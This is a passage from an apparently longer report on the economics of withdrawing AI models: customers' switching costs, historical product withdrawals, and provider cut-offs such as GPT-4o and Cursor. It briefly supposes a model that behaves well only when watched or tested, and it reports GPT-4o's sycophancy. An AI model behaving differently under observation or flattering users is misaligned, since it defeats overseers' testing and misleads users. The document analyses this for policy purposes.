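Moving a long conversation to a new provider also costs money, because the firm loses the discount that providers give on text they have recently processed and stored. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) found that sending a 200,000-token history to a new provider cost about 26 times as much as continuing with the old provider's stored copy. The new provider still charged 44% less than the old one would have charged without a stored copy, so the extra cost came from losing the discount. The firm could get a discount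 again once the new provider had stored the text.

### What a firm learns about its model

Experience with a model can tie a firm to its provider even if the firm's prompts and software are easy to move. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) mathematically analyses a case in which a firm builds a product on one provider's model and a rival provider appears later. While running the product, the firm learns where the model fails and how to adapt it. This experience makes the same provider's next model cheaper to adapt, but reduces the cost of adapting a rival's model less or not at all.

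The provider anticipates this when it sets its price and decides how much technical information to publish. If the firm learns little, the provider charges a high fee and lets it leave later. If the firm learns more, the provider still charges a high fee but publishes less technical information, because that information would also help the firm adapt a rival's model. If the firm learns a great deal, the provider cuts the fee so that the firm uses the model heavily and gains experience it would not want to lose.

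A provider finds it harder to keep the firm when the firm can apply its experience to a rival's model. The prompt experiments suggest that some experience carries over. However, Xu and colleagues do not measure how much real firms learn, and the firm they describe can always stay with its provider. After a provider-level withdrawal, the firm would have to leave and would lose whatever experience did not carry over.

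### Why customers keep paying more

Nagle and Yue (2025) report that 80% of tokens on OpenRouter in 2025 went through closed models, whose developers do not release the model files. These models cost six times as much as open ones on average. Taboga (2026) cites the same research in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, but gives average prices per million tokens of $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, a ratio of about eight. The open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. Taboga concludes that customers were paying for reliability, integration and the chance to avoid migrating.

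Customers with nothing to migrate also pay the higher price, so the price difference overstates the cost of switching. The head of Comment.io, a startup only a few weeks old, had chosen Anthropic and OpenAI models. He told NPR that a cheaper model would not be worth it if his team had to spend two or three more weeks fixing its mistakes. After a withdrawal, a firm has to move to a new model only once, but if the replacement is worse, the firm is worse off for as long as it uses it.

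Since then, open-weight and other models have grown much faster. Taboga estimates that closed models from the four leading US developers fell from 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23% in July. Traffic to those closed models still nearly tripled, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, while traffic to all other models rose from about 3 trillion to 45 trillion. These totals suggest that customers mostly gave new work to cheaper models and left much of their existing work on the closed ones, though they don't show what any individual customer did.

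Economists have also tried to measure how demand responds to price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found an elasticity of −1.11, which means that a 10% price cut raises use by about 11%. The estimate comes from comparing companies that host the same open-weight model, so it measures how readily customers switch hosts rather than models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, compared different models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But cheaper models are often less capable, which could hide customers' response to the price itself. Neither figure shows where customers would go if a model were withdrawn.

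New releases are more informative. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous version fell by almost as much as use of the new one rose, while Demirer and colleagues saw little change in the use of models from OpenAI and Google. Customers evidently saw the new Claude as a close substitute for the old one. A rival's model may also have worked for them, but a release gives them no reason to try one. The market as a whole changes quickly, and none of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier.

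OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably among the quickest to switch models. They are disproportionately young companies and app developers, and nearly half of their use is for programming. OpenRouter's software can also choose the cheapest host for them, which may explain part of the measured response to price. A hospital that must review the security of each new supplier cannot switch as quickly. Yet even on OpenRouter, older models often keep their users after better ones appear. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* calls this surprising and suggests that testing a new model may cost more than it seems or that developers have built their applications around the old one.

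### Using several models without having a spare

Large companies increasingly use models from more than one family. In a survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 81% used three or more families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. The survey covered 100 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). The executives were not a random sample, and the count includes models that a company was only testing. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI.

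Wang and colleagues attribute this to differences in what each provider's models are used for, which also explain why one may not replace another. OpenAI led in customer support and general chatbots, and Anthropic led in software development. Suppose an insurer uses an OpenAI model to answer customers and Claude to write code. If OpenAI withdraws its model, the insurer still has to write new prompts for Claude, connect it to the customer records and check its answers. Its existing contract and completed security review with Anthropic could save it weeks. Even so, Wang and colleagues say that switching costs are rising.

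Usage records show less variety than the survey. Demirer and colleagues studied companies that buy models through Microsoft Azure and found that slightly more than half used only one model in a given month in mid-2025. Most of those using several still put over 90% of their use through one, which suggests they were trying out the others. The data leave out models bought elsewhere, and Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so they probably understate how many companies used more than one provider. They also count two OpenAI models separately, although a company would lose both if all of OpenAI's models were withdrawn.

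### The size of a firm's stake

The most a firm would rationally pay to keep a model is what it would lose without it. This stake is the smaller of two sums:

stake = min(V, M + Q)

V is the value of the business to its owners. M is the cost of migrating to another model, including sales lost during the move, and Q is the value lost because the replacement is worse. The owners will migrate if M + Q is less than V. Otherwise they will close the business, so they cannot lose more than V.

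A hypothetical firm sells software for answering insurance claims and is worth $12 million. If its provider withdraws one model and offers a newer one, the firm spends $40,000 on new prompts and tests and loses $10,000 because some answers are worse. If the provider withdraws all its models, the firm has to rebuild its agents' memory on a rival's model and repeat its customers' security reviews. That costs $500,000, and the firm loses customers worth another $700,000 because the answers are worse. If every model good enough for the work becomes unavailable, the firm could hire people to answer the claims. Recruiting and training them would cost $2 million, and their wages would reduce profit by $18 million over the following years. The owners would close the business instead, because the $20 million total is more than the firm is worth.

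| Withdrawal | Best replacement | M | Q | M + Q | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | The provider's newer model | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| One provider | A rival's model | $500,000 | $700,000 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| A whole class | Human staff | $2 million | $18 million | $20 million | $12 million |

Suppose the firm could join a campaign that would raise the chance of keeping the model by ten percentage points. Joining would be worth up to $5,000 if the firm stood to lose only that model, $120,000 if it stood to lose the provider, and $1.2 million if it stood to lose its last substitute. The firm might sign a letter for a benefit worth $5,000, but it could hire lobbyists for one worth $1.2 million.

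The jump may be smaller in practice because a class-level withdrawal also affects the firm's competitors. The firm's customers could not switch to a better AI product, so some would accept slower answers or higher prices. If that cut the lost profit from $18 million to $8 million, the firm would stay open and have $10 million at stake. That is still far more than it would lose if a rival's model remained available.

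The firm's stake could also rise sharply without a class-level withdrawal if the remaining providers ran short of computing capacity. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI had to pause new subscriptions within days of releasing its Kimi K3 model because demand exceeded its capacity, as Taboga recounts. If other providers did the same after a large rival's models disappeared, a few months' wait for access could ruin a startup.

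### When the replacements share the fault

All of this assumes that the replacement is safe. A fault that comes from training could appear in several models, and the easiest replacements are the most likely to share it. Most of the projects in Kim's study moved to the same provider's next model, which the provider had probably trained with similar methods and data. A company that withdrew a model because the model behaved well only when someone was watching would have good reason to suspect its successor too.

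Open-weight models derived from the same original can share its faults. Developers have published more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone, according to figures that Xu and colleagues cite. Further training might remove a fault or only hide it, and a firm that switched from one derivative to another might not know that both came from the same original.

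Changing provider may not be enough either, because a developer can train its model on the answers of another developer's model, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accusation is contested, and Taboga notes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train Kimi K3. If DeepSeek did train on Claude's answers, a company that switched from Claude to DeepSeek, as Lindy did, might find in its new model some of the hidden fault that had made it leave Claude.

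Taboga argues that distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's answers, does not teach it how the original recovers from its mistakes in long tasks. The copy might also lack some of the original's faults or have new ones. A firm would need to test the copy to find out, and its tests would be least reliable for a model that behaves differently when tested.

A shared fault can therefore turn the loss of one model into the loss of many. The insurance software firm's stake would start at $50,000. It would rise to $1.2 million if investigators found the same fault in the provider's newer model and then in the rest of its models, and to $12 million if they also found the fault in every capable rival. The firm would then have a reason to oppose the investigation as well as the withdrawal, and that reason would be strongest when the fault was most widespread.

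## How dependent industries responded to earlier withdrawals

Governments and companies have tried to remove products that many other businesses relied on, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the BlackBerry email service, third-party cookies and TikTok. The CFC phase-out resembles withdrawing a whole class of AI models, because it applied to every maker. The BlackBerry and TikTok cases are closer to losing one provider, because rival products would have stayed available.

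### CFCs

Manufacturers used CFCs to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, make insulating foam and clean circuit boards. In 1974 two chemists proposed that the chemicals destroy the ozone layer, and in 1978 the United States banned their use in aerosols. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider controls. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts how DuPont, the largest producer, then helped to set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which brought together major producers and firms that used the chemicals.

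The Alliance did not have to fight regulation for long, because public interest faded, the Reagan administration disliked new rules, and the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of ozone loss. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes because customers would not buy a more expensive chemical while CFCs remained legal.

In September 1986 the Alliance accepted international limits, and DuPont then announced that it accepted them too. British scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica the year before, and DuPont's scientists had calculated that growing production would damage the ozone layer in almost every scenario they tried. The company and the Alliance's director also expected strict American rules if the industry did nothing, whereas a treaty would also bind DuPont's European competitors.

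DuPont had a commercial motive too. CFCs had become a commodity with thin margins. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and it expected that few rivals could make them. Customers would pay that price only if governments restricted CFCs.

A company could accept limits on CFCs and still object to cuts. When governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, a DuPont spokeswoman said that the treaty did not need to impose cutbacks and that substitutes were five to seven years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. Six months later, after new measurements of ozone loss, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The phase-out went ahead even though large users, DuPont's political allies for years, worried about billions of dollars' worth of equipment that needed the chemicals.

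Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, finds that most CFC users stayed out of the dispute until after the treaty and were too varied to coordinate. CFCs were also a small part of a refrigerator's price, so few users faced what Colgan and colleagues call an existential threat.

Electronics companies had insisted that they could not easily replace CFC solvents. They found other ways to clean circuit boards, or made cleaning unnecessary, and world consumption of the main solvent fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Refrigerator makers waited for the chemical companies to supply a replacement, and their sector's use of ozone-depleting chemicals kept rising until 1990. A customer's claim that a product is essential therefore deserves some doubt, especially before the customer has had to look for an alternative.

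### Exemptions for farmers

The Montreal Protocol later added methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. The United States first planned to end production in 2001. In October 1998 Congress barred the EPA from ending it before 2005, according to the EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2015). Growers gained four years, although the change also brought the United States into line with the treaty's deadline for developed countries.

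After 2005, governments could still request exemptions for critical uses. A use qualified only if growers had no workable alternative and losing the gas would significantly disrupt the market. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) lists the amounts that the treaty's members approved:

| Year | Developed countries, tonnes | United States, tonnes |
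|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 9,553 |
| 2009 | 5,255 | 4,262 |
| 2012 | 1,261 | 994 |
| 2016 | 270 | 235 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 0 |

US exemptions for methyl bromide from 2005 to 2016 total about 41,900 tonnes, 1.6 times the country's consumption in 1991. Growers and distributors also had stocks. The EPA's *Methyl Bromide* page puts the US stockpile at 12,994 tonnes at the end of 2004, more than the exemption for 2005.

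Officials became stricter about exemptions from the methyl bromide ban as alternatives spread. The EPA rejected 2016 requests from Florida's strawberry and tomato growers, California's almond growers and the country's golf course superintendents because it found that they all had workable alternatives. California's strawberry growers kept their exemption until the end of that year. Canada received the last exemption, 2.85 tonnes for strawberry plants in 2025, and promised not to request another for 2026, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*. Quarantine and shipping treatments remain outside the ban.

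The exemptions for methyl bromide delayed its withdrawal by many years but did not prevent it. They were tolerable because each tonne added only a little to the damage, whereas a dangerous AI model might cause a disaster even if only one customer were exempt.

### BlackBerry

BlackBerry phones relied on an email service run by Research In Motion (RIM), a Canadian company. NTP, which owned patents on wireless email, sued RIM and asked a federal court in Virginia to stop the service in the United States. Other devices could handle email, but agencies would have needed time to replace all their BlackBerrys.

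In November 2005 the US Justice Department told the court that any order had to let federal workers keep using their BlackBerrys. Stoughton, of the Associated Press, reported that the government had as many as 200,000 users. The department also asked for 90 days to list the workers it wanted to exempt, according to the legal news service Out-Law. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, called the intervention "nearly unprecedented" in Kellner (2005), *For RIM*.

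NTP replied that it had never meant to cut off the government, but officials objected that neither company had shown how to distinguish government users from everyone else on the network, as BetaNews' *Government Steps In on RIM-NTP Case* reports. By February 2006 the department had given the court a list of 138 agencies that relied on the service, including the CIA and the FBI, according to JURIST's *DOJ asks judge to exempt government from possible BlackBerry shutdown* (2006).

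The judge heard arguments on 24 February but did not order a shutdown. On 3 March RIM paid NTP $612.5 million to settle the case, and the service continued for everyone.

The government's filing probably strengthened RIM's position, because protecting federal workers might have required leaving the whole network on. But NTP wanted payment, so RIM could end the threat by paying. That would not work with a regulator that considered a model dangerous. Exemptions would also be easier to arrange than they were for BlackBerry, because a model provider can identify its direct customers by their accounts, though this would not help customers whose dependence is hidden.

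### Third-party cookies

A third-party cookie is a small file that a browser stores for a site other than the one the user is visiting. Advertisers use these cookies to follow people across the web. In January 2020 Google announced it would remove them from its Chrome browser within two years and offer replacement tools called the Privacy Sandbox.

Advertisers and publishers objected that Google would control the replacement for cookies while competing with them for advertising money. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation in January 2021. It later explained that removing the cookies "could have weakened competition in the digital advertising sector". In June 2021 Google offered to give the CMA 60 days' notice before removing any cookies. In February 2022 the CMA accepted broader promises, including one to restrict the cookies only with the CMA's approval,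 according to IAPP's *UK competition regulator, Google settle on Privacy Sandbox commitments* (2022).

Google postponed removing third-party cookies from Chrome several times. In July 2024 it abandoned the plan and proposed letting users choose instead. The CMA's *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes* records that in April 2025 Google dropped the new prompt that would have offered this choice. The CMA released Google from its promises on 17 October 2025. By then Google was retiring many of the replacement tools, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority issued decision releasing commitments on Google's Privacy Sandbox*.

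Movement for an Open Web, the campaign group whose complaint led to the investigation, called this a victory in MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments*. The group had reason to claim credit, and the CMA's intervention made removal harder. But the CMA never ordered Google to keep the cookies, and Google's own advertising business also used them. According to AdExchanger, the UK's privacy regulator had wanted the cookies removed and said it was disappointed.

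An AI provider could face a similar complaint if it withdrew a model from other companies while keeping a better one for its own applications. However, the cookie dispute lasted years, and Google did not claim an emergency.

### TikTok

TikTok's American venture says that 200 million Americans and 7.5 million businesses use the app, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026). Instagram and YouTube also carry short videos, but sellers who move there cannot transfer their TikTok followers.

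In March 2024, TikTok urged its users to phone their representatives about a bill to ban the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. Many did, but a House committee approved the bill 50–0 the same day, and Congress passed the law later that year. A group of creators sued to block it, and TikTok paid their legal costs, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

TikTok went offline for 14 hours that month, until Donald Trump said he would delay the ban, according to ABC News' *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that as president he repeatedly postponed enforcement while negotiating a sale. The White House and the Chinese government agreed on the outline of a deal in September 2025.

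The deal to divest TikTok's American business closed on 22 January 2026, a day before the final deadline. Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX together own 45% of the business, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), and ByteDance kept 19.9%. ABC News reports that some experts doubt the deal satisfies the law, which forbids any operational relationship between ByteDance and the American business.

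TikTok's creators and sellers lost in Congress and in court. Trump kept the app running, but he had other reasons to do so. He was negotiating with China, American investors wanted to buy the business, and he had credited TikTok with helping him win young voters. The app's 200 million users may also have influenced him without campaigning, as fossil fuel companies influenced early climate policy, but nobody can fully separate that influence from the diplomacy.

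The sale at least addressed the stated danger of Chinese control, but selling a misaligned model would not fix the misalignment.

### Comparing the explanations

| Case | Who depended on it | Substitute | What they sought, and how | What the owner wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Makers of refrigerators, foam, aerosols and electronics | Good for aerosols; slower and dearer for refrigeration | Fewer controls, then a gradual phase-out, through a lobby shared with producers | To keep selling CFCs; from 1986, to sell substitutes | Governments phased CFCs out |
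| BlackBerry | Businesses and government agencies | Other email devices, after a disruptive change | An exemption for government users, through a court filing | To keep the service | RIM paid to settle, and the service continued |
| Third-party cookies | Advertisers and publishers | Google's own tools, which rivals distrusted | A halt to the removal, through a competition regulator | To remove the cookies, until 2024 | Google kept the cookies |
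| TikTok | Creators and sellers | Rival apps, without the same followers | An end to the ban, through Congress and the courts | To keep the app and its ownership | The app stayed, mostly under new owners |

The availability of substitutes explains how quickly businesses switched better than it explains whether the withdrawal happened. Aerosol and electronics companies stopped using CFCs quickly once they had alternatives, and methyl bromide exemptions shrank for the same reason. But BlackBerry and TikTok both survived even though their users had other options. Companies may also develop a substitute only because they expect a ban. DuPont shelved its research into CFC substitutes when the threat of regulation faded in the early 1980s and resumed it in 1986.

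The outcome matched the owner's wishes in three of the four cases. Governments phased out CFCs after the largest producer came to favour limits. RIM and ByteDance wanted to keep their services running and did, though ByteDance gave up most of its ownership. Google is the exception because it originally wanted to remove the cookies and did not, although the outcome did match what it wanted in 2025.

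How well users are organised is a poorer guide to the outcome. The CFC users shared a well-connected lobby with the producers and still lost the chemicals. TikTok could reach millions of users through its own app, but it lost the vote. A small campaign group did better against Google because a regulator with power over the company took up the group's complaint. Dependent businesses seem to do best when one public authority has a reason to restrain another authority or the owner. An AI company's customers might therefore achieve more by complaining to a competition regulator than by protesting to the company.

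The CFC case also suggests that an industry may not unite against the withdrawal of a whole class of products. DuPont broke with other producers because it expected to profit from selling substitutes. Large AI providers might do the same if they could sell a safer kind of model that smaller rivals could not build, but they would have much less reason to do so without one.

Four cases are too few to establish any of these explanations as a rule. If each outcome were a coin toss, a given explanation would fit at least three of the four cases 31% of the time. With three independent explanations, the chance that at least one would do so is about two in three. The cases are also famous because people fought over them. Companies retire products every week without a dispute, as AI providers do with old models, and a fair test would have to include those withdrawals. None of the four cases involved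 a danger that could become irreversible within days, so they provide little evidence of how businesses would respond to such a danger.

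## What happened when providers cut off firms that relied on them

Platform owners have sometimes reversed decisions after protests, but rarely when the protesters were businesses built on the platform. Twitter and Reddit let most of the apps that depended on them close in 2023. The clearest reversal by an AI provider came in August 2025, when OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after complaints from people who used it in ChatGPT, though companies that used the model through the API had never lost it.

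### Twitter and Reddit

In January 2023 Twitter blocked Tweetbot, Twitterrific and other apps that people used to read the site, without notice. About a week later it changed its rules to forbid apps that replaced its own. No other company could supply Twitter's posts, so the developers shut down their apps.

Twitter then ended most free use of its API. New York's transport authority, which faced a reported bill of $50,000 a month, stopped posting service alerts on the site in late April. Within a week Twitter restored free access for public bodies that post weather, transport and emergency alerts. The authority could leave because it had its own website and apps for reaching passengers, and Twitter gave up little by restoring its free access.

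Reddit, a site of discussion forums run by volunteers, announced that starting in July 2023 it would charge apps 24 cents per 1,000 requests. Christian Selig, who made the popular app Apollo, learned the price about 30 days before it took effect. Apollo sent 7 billion requests a month, so it would have owed about $20 million a year, or about $2.50 a month for each user. That was more than twice what Selig charged subscribers.

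On 12 June more than 8,000 Reddit forums closed to the public in protest, many for two days. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told staff that the blackout had not significantly affected revenue and would pass. The company warned moderators who kept their forums closed that it could replace them. Apollo and several other apps shut down at the end of the month.

The protesters won two small concessions. Reddit kept its API free for non-commercial apps for people with disabilities and for tools that help moderators. It announced the exemption for accessibility apps after moderators had called the blackout but before it began. Neither kind of software took much advertising revenue from Reddit, and the moderators' tools saved the company work.

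### Windsurf and its expected buyer

In June 2025 Varun Mohan, chief executive of the coding tool Windsurf, said that Anthropic had given the company less than five days' notice before cutting nearly all its direct access to Claude 3 models. He added that Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity. In *AI providers have already used their control over access*, an article credited to ChatGPT-6, Hetzscholdt (2026) notes that Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan publicly gave Windsurf's possible sale to OpenAI as a major reason for the cut. Kaplan also said that Anthropic was short of computing power.

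Windsurf bought some Claude capacity from other companies that host the model and let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts. It also stopped offering Claude to free users and cut the price of Google's Gemini. The product kept running, though some customers lost the model they preferred or had to pay for it separately.

Public complaints did not change Anthropic's decision. In July the sale to OpenAI fell through and another startup, Cognition, bought Windsurf. Cognition then announced that Windsurf's users again had full access to the latest Claude models. Anthropic restored the service once its main reason for cutting it had gone, so the change of owner explains the reversal better than Windsurf's protest does.

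In August 2025, Anthropic also revoked OpenAI's own access to Claude. According to Hetzscholdt, Anthropic said OpenAI had broken a ban on using the service to build competing products. OpenAI had its own models to use instead, and it left its API open to Anthropic.

### GPT-4o leaves, returns and leaves again

OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it released GPT-5. It gave users no notice and presented the change as a way to spare them from choosing among models. Many people missed GPT-4o's warmer manner or had built their working habits around the model. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored their access within days.

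The concession required little extra work because OpenAI was already running GPT-4o for API customers. GPT-5 also remained the default, so OpenAI kept most of the simplification it had wanted. Subscribers had some leverage because they paid by the month and could switch to a rival's chatbot. But most were individuals, not downstream businesses.

The episode is still the closest of these cases to customers keeping a harmful model in service. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was at the centre of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions, and that it remained OpenAI's worst model for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI knew about the problem before August 2025, because it had rolled back an especially sycophantic version in April. However, safety was not its reason for removing the model in August, and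 the best-known lawsuit came two weeks after it had agreed to bring GPT-4o back. Protest therefore kept a model with a known fault in ChatGPT for another six months, but OpenAI was not then arguing that the fault justified withdrawing it.

In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Altman had promised plenty of notice, but users got about two weeks. TechRadar described those unhappy with the decision as a small but passionate group. This time OpenAI went ahead, though it kept the model in the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

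By then GPT-4o accounted for only 0.1% of daily traffic, according to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026), and newer models let users adjust the tone of the answers. OpenAI had given in to users, waited for most of them to switch models, and then removed GPT-4o when much less was at stake. This approach works well for an ordinary retirement, but a provider that had found a dangerous fault could not wait six months for its users to switch.

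### Subscriptions that powered other companies' tools

Anthropic charges API customers per token but also sells monthly subscriptions that cover its own apps, including Claude Code. Some independent coding tools, such as OpenCode, let people log in with a subscription and sent requests that looked as if they came from Claude Code. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked these requests without notice. It said the tools broke its terms and produced unusual traffic that made problems hard to diagnose.

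In April Anthropic extended the restriction to OpenClaw, an agent that can work for hours unattended. Subscribers got about a day's notice that they would have to pay separately for such use. Anthropic said it had not designed its subscriptions for the way these tools used its models. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and had since joined OpenAI, said he had tried to dissuade Anthropic but had only delayed the change by a week.

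These customers could leave easily. Soon after the January block, OpenCode added support for OpenAI subscriptions. Developers could also keep using Claude in any tool by paying API prices, so they had lost only a discount. Anthropic offered subscribers a one-off credit worth a month's fee and a discount on prepaid use, but it did not withdraw the April change in response to the initial protest.

### A year to leave the Assistants API

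The Assistants API was an OpenAI service that stored conversations for developers and let a model search files and run code. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that it would shut the service down on 26 August 2026. It wanted developers to move to the Responses API, a newer interface that did the same work and gave access to the same models.

Developers who depended on the service had to rewrite part of their software. OpenAI offered no tool for moving stored conversations automatically, so companies that wanted to keep their customers' old chats had to transfer them themselves. That could be a lot of work, but nobody had to find a new provider or test an unfamiliar model. Developers also had a year, which was long enough to fit the work around other projects. The change provoked no campaign comparable to the one over GPT-4o.

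When providers give long notice, customers who might otherwise protest seem to prepare for the deadline instead. Kim's study of retired models is consistent with this, since far fewer developers moved late when they had a year's notice. Long notice also gives customers more time to organise, but few seem to do so when the replacement is good.

### Cursor keeps OpenAI's models

Cursor, another AI coding tool, had used OpenAI's models for nearly four years when SpaceX bought it in August 2026 for $60 billion. SpaceX also owns xAI, which makes the rival Grok models. Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI said it intended to end its contract with Cursor on 12 November, giving 76 days' notice. This was the longest notice the contract allowed, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. Until then, Cursor would keep the OpenAI models it already had but get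 no new ones.

OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It accused Twitter of breaking an earlier contract after Elon Musk bought the company, and noted that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it only a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners, so it might have lost that right if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved.

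OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because Cursor competes with its coding tool, Codex. The market research firm IDC argued that the decision turned access to models into "a competitive instrument" (*OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding*, 2026). Both motives could have been real, and an outsider would have had trouble telling which one drove the decision. Proposals for neutrality duties try to solve this problem.

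The announcement drew nearly 14 million views on X within about two days. But Cursor was in a strong position. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) quotes a post by Cursor's co-founder, Michael Truell, saying that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic. Within hours, Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to a report on Euronext. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor also had a Grok model it had built with SpaceX, its future owner.

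Individual developers could partly get around the cut-off. OpenAI told them they could connect their own API keys to Cursor or run Codex inside it. But Popular AI pointed out that a personal key would not work with several features, including Cursor's automatic model selection and its cloud agents. A company that had built its routine around those agents would have had to switch models or rebuild the routine elsewhere.

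The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November, and by early December it had still announced no new end date, as AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reported. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement under which Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, the model OpenAI had said in August it needed to protect.

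OpenAI attributed the reversal to technical progress by the two companies (Constantin, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, 2026). The deal includes stronger protections on how customers may use the models and their outputs, but neither side disclosed the financial terms (Dunya News, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026). SpaceX may have agreed to pay more or to accept closer checks. OpenAI may also have meant the August notice from the start as a way to get a better contract. Developers' complaints may have helped, but a private negotiation between two large companies explains the result at least as well.

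### Why some decisions changed

The table compares the cases. Its entries on the cost of keeping customers are judgements, because the companies have not published the figures.

| Case | Notice | Who objected | Cheap to keep them? | Could they leave? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter apps, 2023 | None | Makers of rival apps | No, they diverted users from Twitter's own app | No | Apps closed |
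| Twitter public alerts, 2023 | About a month | Public agencies | Yes | Yes | Free access restored |
| Reddit apps, 2023 | About 30 days | Makers of rival apps, moderators and users | No, except for accessibility and moderation tools | App makers could not; users could | Most large apps closed; small exemptions |
| Windsurf, 2025 | Under five days | A paying customer that a rival might buy | No, computing power was short | Partly | Access restored after the sale failed |
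| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | ChatGPT users, many of them subscribers | Yes | Yes | Restored within days |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | About two weeks | A small group of users | Less so, given the lawsuits | Yes | Removed from ChatGPT |
| Tools using Claude subscriptions, 2026 | None in January; about a day in April | Subscribers and toolmakers | No | Yes | Limits stayed at first, with credits and discounts |
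| Assistants API, 2026 | One year | Few developers | No, OpenAI would have had to maintain two systems | Yes | Service ended, with a replacement |
| Cursor, 2026 | 76 days | A paying customer that a rival had bought | Probably, once the two sides had agreed on protections | Mostly | New agreement before any cut-off |

Being able to leave did not guarantee that customers would get their way. OpenCode's users could move to OpenAI, and Anthropic let them go. A threat to leave matters only if the provider makes money from the customers who might go. Suppose a subscriber pays $200 a month and runs an agent that uses $500 worth of computing power. The provider is $300 a month better off if that person cancels. By contrast, suppose 100,000 subscribers each pay $20 a month and cost $8 to serve, and a tenth of them will cancel unless an old model comes back. The provider would lose $120,000 of profit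 a month, so it should restore the model if doing so costs less than that.

Competing with the provider usually hurt a firm, as it did the Twitter and Reddit apps and Windsurf. This roughly fits Besanson's model, in which a provider squeezes its competitors. But Cursor's owner was one of OpenAI's fiercest rivals and still got a deal. Unlike Apollo, it could have carried on without its supplier, and it had something to offer in return, such as enforceable limits on how SpaceX used the models.

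A rival with less to offer may do better with a regulator. Hetzscholdt notes that when a change to Meta's terms kept other companies' AI assistants off WhatsApp, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore their access while the competition case continued. The Commission could still decide for Meta, but the order fits the pattern of the cookie dispute.

The clearest similarity among the reversals is that the owner could back down without losing what it had wanted from the change. OpenAI restored GPT-4o and kept GPT-5 as the default. Reddit exempted accessibility apps and still got rid of its commercial competitors. In Cursor's case the new protections addressed OpenAI's stated objection, and in Windsurf's case the objection had disappeared. This explanation comes from the same few cases it explains, so it needs testing on others.

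If it holds, customers would find it harder to stop a provider from withdrawing a model it sincerely considers dangerous. The provider could offer credits or help with switching, but keeping the model available would preserve at least some of the danger. Compromise is easier over misuse than over misalignment, because a provider might accept tighter controls like those in the Cursor deal.

### Disputes with a willing provider

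In all these cases, the company that owned the product wanted the change, and customers had to argue with that company because no one else could keep the product running. The cases therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if a government ordered a withdrawal and the provider resisted, since the provider and its customers would then be on the same side.

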